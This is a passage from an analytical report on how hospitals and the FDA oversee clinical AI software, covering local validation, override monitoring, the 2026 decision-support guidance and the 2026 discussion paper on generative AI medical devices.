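Hospitals usually start with training. At the TREWS hospital, clinicians valued being able to question the development team about its design choices in educational sessions. Schwartz and colleagues also found that training helped clinicians feel they understood CONCERN. But neither team compared trained clinicians with untrained ones, and clinicians who feel they understand a program may not use it well. All the Norwegian doctors had completed standard training, including the two who left the software running.

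The interviews suggest that hospitals should spend little of a training session on how machine learning works, because clinicians at the TREWS hospital didn't think knowing this would change their decisions. They would probably benefit more from learning which patients and diseases the software covers, what a missing alert means and what to do when they disagree with the software. The same session could include practice on real errors, as the laboratory studies suggest.

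The case for local testing is stronger, because a maker's accuracy figures often don't hold elsewhere. Kunst's team found this with the stroke software at one of its two hospitals. Wong and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 with a widely used sepsis model. On an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.63 in practice, while its developer had claimed 0.73 to 0.83.

A hospital can find such gaps before launch by running the software on its own past patients, or on current patients without showing anyone the results. An emergency physician in Henry's study wanted to know whether the validation group "looks like the patients that I'm treating", and a local test addresses that concern directly. The test can also help a hospital choose an alert threshold, if the maker allows this. Clinicians at the TREWS hospital had some say over how sensitive the alerts were.

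Testing a device once isn't enough, because patients and equipment change. When COVID-19 patients began arriving at 24 US hospitals, alerts from the sepsis model more than doubled because it couldn't reliably distinguish COVID-19 from bacterial sepsis. A hospital that tracked the weekly number of alerts would have noticed the increase. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report significant changes in training data or conditions of use to the FDA every quarter, which would help hospitals too small to monitor devices themselves. The FDA does not currently require such reports for AI devices in general.

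Local testing measures the software, so a hospital also needs to monitor what its clinicians do with the output. Many hospitals start by counting overrides, the times a clinician rejects an alert or recommendation, but the count is easy to misread. At the rates seen with TREWS, about 380 of 1,000 evaluated alerts would be for patients with confirmed sepsis. A team that judged every alert correctly would override the other 620, or 62%, whereas accepting every alert would bring the override rate to zero but give many patients treatment they didn't need.

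The hospital therefore has to check afterwards whether clinicians were right to accept or dismiss the alerts. It could review a sample of dismissed alerts to find patients who turned out to have sepsis, and a sample of accepted alerts to find patients who didn't. Showing clinicians the results might also change how they respond to alerts. When Henry's team asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some mentioned seeing a case in which they had dismissed the alert and the patient later had sepsis. Such cases are vivid, though, and showing only these would teach doctors to accept false alarms, so the hospital would have to show them correct dismissals as well.

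Override logs include only patients for whom the software produced an alert, so they leave out the patients it missed. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, which means it missed 18 of every 100 patients with sepsis. To learn whether clinicians still caught those cases promptly, a hospital would need to review its confirmed sepsis cases and find the ones without an alert. A radiology department could similarly review cancers that the software hadn't marked.

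A clinic could also measure how well its doctors perform colonoscopies without AI. The Polish centres could make this comparison because their software switched itself off on certain days. A clinic that turned its software off for a few days each month would need many months of data, since even the Polish doctors each did too few examinations for reliable individual results. Patients examined on those days might also miss any benefit of the software. That is harder to justify for less experienced doctors, who found more polyps with the software in Norway.

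## Decision support that needs no clearance, and generative AI devices

Doctors also take advice from software that the FDA has never reviewed. For example, a program that warns of a dangerous interaction between two drugs usually isn't legally a medical device, even though a doctor may change a prescription because of it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded such software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on these criteria, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text.

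### The four criteria

| Criterion | What the software must do | What fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from sensors or test instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements | Software that reads a CT scan or a heart tracing |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a guideline | Software that works on a stream of glucose readings |
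| Recommendations | Support or give recommendations to a health care professional | Software that advises patients, or that directs the professional's decision |
| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it | Software that hides which information it used |

Decision support software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt from clearance. ContaCT, OsteoDetect, Transpara and GI Genius don't qualify because they analyse images, however their makers intend doctors to use the output. Sepsis software works mostly from patients' records, but the FDA lists sepsis alerts among its examples of devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support urgent decisions.

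The rule on inputs depends more on the form of the data than on the medical question. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous monitor are a pattern. A radiologist's written report is also information, so a program that suggests follow-up from the report may need no clearance, but one that reads the scan itself needs it. The FDA also counts a summary of a cleared detection aid's output, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present", as information. An unreviewed program could therefore base its advice on a cleared program's marks, including incorrect ones.

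For cleared devices, the intended degree of reliance affects the wording of the label. Under the independent-review criterion, it can decide whether the FDA regulates the product at all. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly identified its users and patients, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons:

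- Doctors can't see which information the software took from the record.
- They don't know whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which patients the data covered.
- They can't see which variables had most influenced the recommendation.

If the company disclosed all this, the same algorithm would apparently need no clearance. None of the four criteria sets a minimum for how often the recommendation has to be right.

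### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version dated 28 September 2022, according to the National Law Review. The agency reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are law.

| Issue | 2022 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One recommendation instead of a list | Generally a reason to fail the recommendations criterion | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
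| Urgent decisions | Failed the recommendations criterion | Fail the independent-review criterion |
| Automation bias | Relevant to the recommendations criterion | Relevant to the independent-review criterion |
| What clinicians should see | Enough to review the basis of the recommendation | The same, with more emphasis on plain language and avoiding information overload |

The 2022 column is based on accounts by lawyers and consultants. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists the looser treatment of single recommendations as one of three main changes. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that more software goes unregulated because urgency and automation bias were dropped from the recommendations criterion.

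That conclusion looks wrong for urgent software. In the 2026 text, the FDA does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Such software is therefore still a device, though for a different reason. The leniency on single recommendations doesn't apply to it, because that leniency covers only software that meets the other criteria.

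The change on single recommendations matters more. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* calls the new route narrow but notes that the FDA did not define "only clinically appropriate option". The agency's examples suggest that it reads the phrase generously. In one, the software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, though doctors can often choose between several reasonable drugs.

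Law firms disagree about how much the FDA has deregulated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the agency's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, as saying the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation", but sees no fundamental shift. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. The change seems substantial for software that gives a single, non-urgent recommendation, but it makes little difference to stroke alerts, sepsis alerts or anything that reads an image.

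### One product under both versions

Suppose a company sells family doctors a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA gives almost exactly this example.

| Criterion | Under the 2022 guidance | Under the 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Passes, since it uses single measurements and test results | Passes |
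| Information | Passes | Passes |
| Recommendations | Very probably fails, since it gives one prediction and no list of options | Still gives one specific output, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Independent review | Passes if doctors can review the basis | Passes if doctors can review the basis |
| Result | Very probably needs clearance | Can go on sale without clearance |

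The example fits the FDA's condition badly. An 18% risk of a heart attack is a prediction, not a treatment option, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is the only appropriate option. Companies with other kinds of risk score may reasonably hope that the FDA will treat their products the same way.

Small changes would bring the program back under regulation. The FDA would treat the program as a device it intends to regulate if the program predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, or if the company added genetic data without established relevance to the prediction. A version for patients would also be a device, although the FDA has separate policies that may spare low-risk products from enforcement.

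### Whether clinicians can review a machine-learning output

The FDA recommends that companies meet the independent-review criterion by telling the clinician what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and what is known or missing for the individual patient. It recommends this "regardless of the complexity of the software", so a clinician doesn't have to be able to repeat the calculation.

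This works well for software that applies a published guideline. In another of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. A doctor who doubts the list can open the guideline and check each match.

With machine learning, a doctor can review the evidence for a program in general much better than the reasons for a particular answer. If the heart program gives a patient an 18% risk, the doctor may notice from the inputs that someone typed a blood pressure of 190 instead of 130. She can also check the validation results. If only 9% of similar patients went on to have heart problems, she has good reason to discount the figure. But if the inputs are correct and the results don't cover patients like hers, she can't tell from the screen that 18% is too high.

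The FDA treats urgent software differently mainly because it expects automation bias to increase when clinicians have no time to consider other information. That is plausible, though the pathology experiments described earlier gave mixed results on time pressure. A less urgent decision does not guarantee a review, since a family doctor with a full waiting room may also lack the time.

The legal test also depends on what the maker intends rather than what doctors do. A company can design its software so that doctors can review its recommendations, and write that they should use their own judgement, but every doctor may still follow the recommendations without reviewing them. Jabbour's experiment on withheld predictions gives little reason to expect such an instruction to prevent this.

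The FDA suggests in the guidance that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. A good test would put a wrong blood pressure into some of the heart program's cases and count how many doctors noticed. But the FDA would not normally see the result, because a company that considers its product exempt doesn't submit an application.

Docnotes (2026), a health technology blog, agrees that clinicians should understand a recommendation but objects that "explanation quality will vary, automation bias is real". In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on giving physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust", and it plans to work with regulators and developers on standards for that information. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that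 no national policy governs the development and adoption of AI that isn't a device.

The exclusion makes sense for drug-interaction warnings and guideline lookups, which doctors can check against a source they already trust. Reviewing every such tool would take up the FDA's time for little benefit. The exclusion is harder to defend for machine-learning predictions. Software outside the device rules has no public summary and no entry on the FDA's list, and its maker doesn't have to file device incident reports. Researchers therefore lack even the incomplete records they have for cleared devices.

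### Why open-ended answers are hard to label

ContaCT answers one question about one kind of scan, so a few sentences can describe its intended use. Generative AI, by contrast, produces new text or other content in response to whatever the user enters. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that rewording a question can change the answer, and that another company may supply the underlying model and update it after the device goes on sale.

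Suppose a company intends a chatbot to explain laboratory results to patients. A patient asks what his potassium level means, then mentions chest pain and asks whether the pain can wait until Monday. Any direct answer would be advice about emergency care, which the company did not intend to offer. But if the company blocks such questions, a patient who is having a heart attack could get no answer.

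The FDA addressed these problems in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It doesn't set out what evidence companies should submit, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

It is also unclear whether any generative device is on the market. MedTech Dive reports that no device on sale uses generative AI "in a regulated way". But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model to hold the conversation and a fixed protocol to determine the medical content. The two accounts may differ only on whether such a product counts as a generative device.

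### Risk by autonomy and consequences

In the paper, the FDA proposes judging each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong answer would be. Innolitics gives these examples from it:

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
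| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would assess how a conversation might realistically develop, because one that begins with general information can end with instructions. It would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary trips to the emergency department as harm. Functions for patients might rank as riskier because patients often can't recognise a wrong answer.

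In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not make the advice less directive. That is a sensible standard, and the agency could apply it to conventional devices too. A program that prints "NOT DETECTED" on an X-ray influences the doctor in much the same way whatever its manual says about clinical judgement.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the framework does not settle which generative functions are devices, how its risk levels correspond to the three device classes, or how much testing each level would require.

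### Testing a device like a doctor

A generative device can receive far too many different questions for anyone to test them all. Medical schools have the same problem with doctors, so the FDA took physician training as its model for a "competency" assessment. A company would start with *benchmarking*, which means running the finished product through large sets of test cases without real patients. Innolitics lists ten areas in four groups:

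- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the intended scope, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication.
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions, and performance across groups of patients.
- **Agentic conduct:** for software that carries out several steps by itself, planning safely and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions.

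Communication includes automation bias, so the FDA is at least considering it. But a benchmark can only measure features of an answer that might encourage over-reliance, such as unjustified confidence, and not whether a tired doctor would accept the answer.

The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The paper lists five approaches, which need not include a prospective study for every device:

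| Approach | Does it show how clinicians respond to the output? |
| --- | --- |
| Running the device on past patients' data | No |
| Running it during real care with the output hidden | No |
| Having it interact with actors playing patients | Not usually |
| Asking clinicians to judge its answers to real cases | Only as judges, not as users |
| Following its use in a prospective study | Yes, if the study records their decisions |

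A generative device for clinicians could therefore pass the first four without any evidence of how it affects their decisions. Triage software has the same gap, but it matters more for generative devices because clinicians can find a fluent paragraph much more persuasive than a flag.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for changes in performance over time. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this, arguing that studies before sale test a single version under fixed conditions. It has a commercial interest, since it helps companies bring such devices to market. Repeated benchmarks would be a good way to catch changes to the underlying model. But patients would bear the risk until monitoring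 revealed a problem, and the value of monitoring would depend on how quickly the company had to act.

The FDA suggests that it could learn more about the underlying models if their developers voluntarily filed confidential information for device makers to cite. Device makers would still have to evaluate their own finished products.

Covington expects formal policy on generative AI devices to take months or even years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from decisions on individual products, and the same may happen with generative AI.

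### Responses in October and November 2026

The comment period closed on 19 October. Patients, health care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because, they argue, the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association (AHA) sent its recommendations on the last day of the consultation (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In an earlier consultation, the AHA (2025) had asked for risk-based standards under which vendors and developers would evaluate devices after deployment.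 The AMA also called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. It has separately argued for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

The providers' argument is convincing for anything that only the developer can see. A hospital can't inspect the training data, and it may not know when the underlying model changes. The argument is less convincing for local use, since the hospital knows much better than the developer how much time its doctors have to check an answer. The FDA could require more testing and monitoring from developers, but it couldn't settle who pays when a patient sues, which depends mostly on state law.

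Industry's position is not simply opposed to regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by autonomy and consequences. The Chamber, a federation whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, asks for several changes:

- The FDA should decide whether a function is a device before it assesses the risk.
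- It should publish objective criteria with worked examples, so that similar products get similar ratings.
- A rating should guide the evidence required, but not automatically determine the device's class or route to market.
- Requirements should rise gradually with risk, so that companies don't design products around a boundary.
- Tests should cover specific tasks, because "competency" suggests a general ability that the software may not have.

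The request for worked examples is reasonable, because an undefined phrase has already caused trouble in the guidance on decision support. The objection to "competency" is also fair, because a doctor who passes an exam on drug doses has years of other training, while a model's good score on doses may reveal little about how it handles chest pain.

The Chamber also wants risk ratings to depend partly on whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. A company could then lower its product's rating by adding a clinician to check the answers. The lower rating would be justified only if the clinician caught most of the errors, which the experiments with wrong advice give good reason to doubt. The FDA could ask companies that claim a lower rating to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch when they have only as much time as they would in practice.
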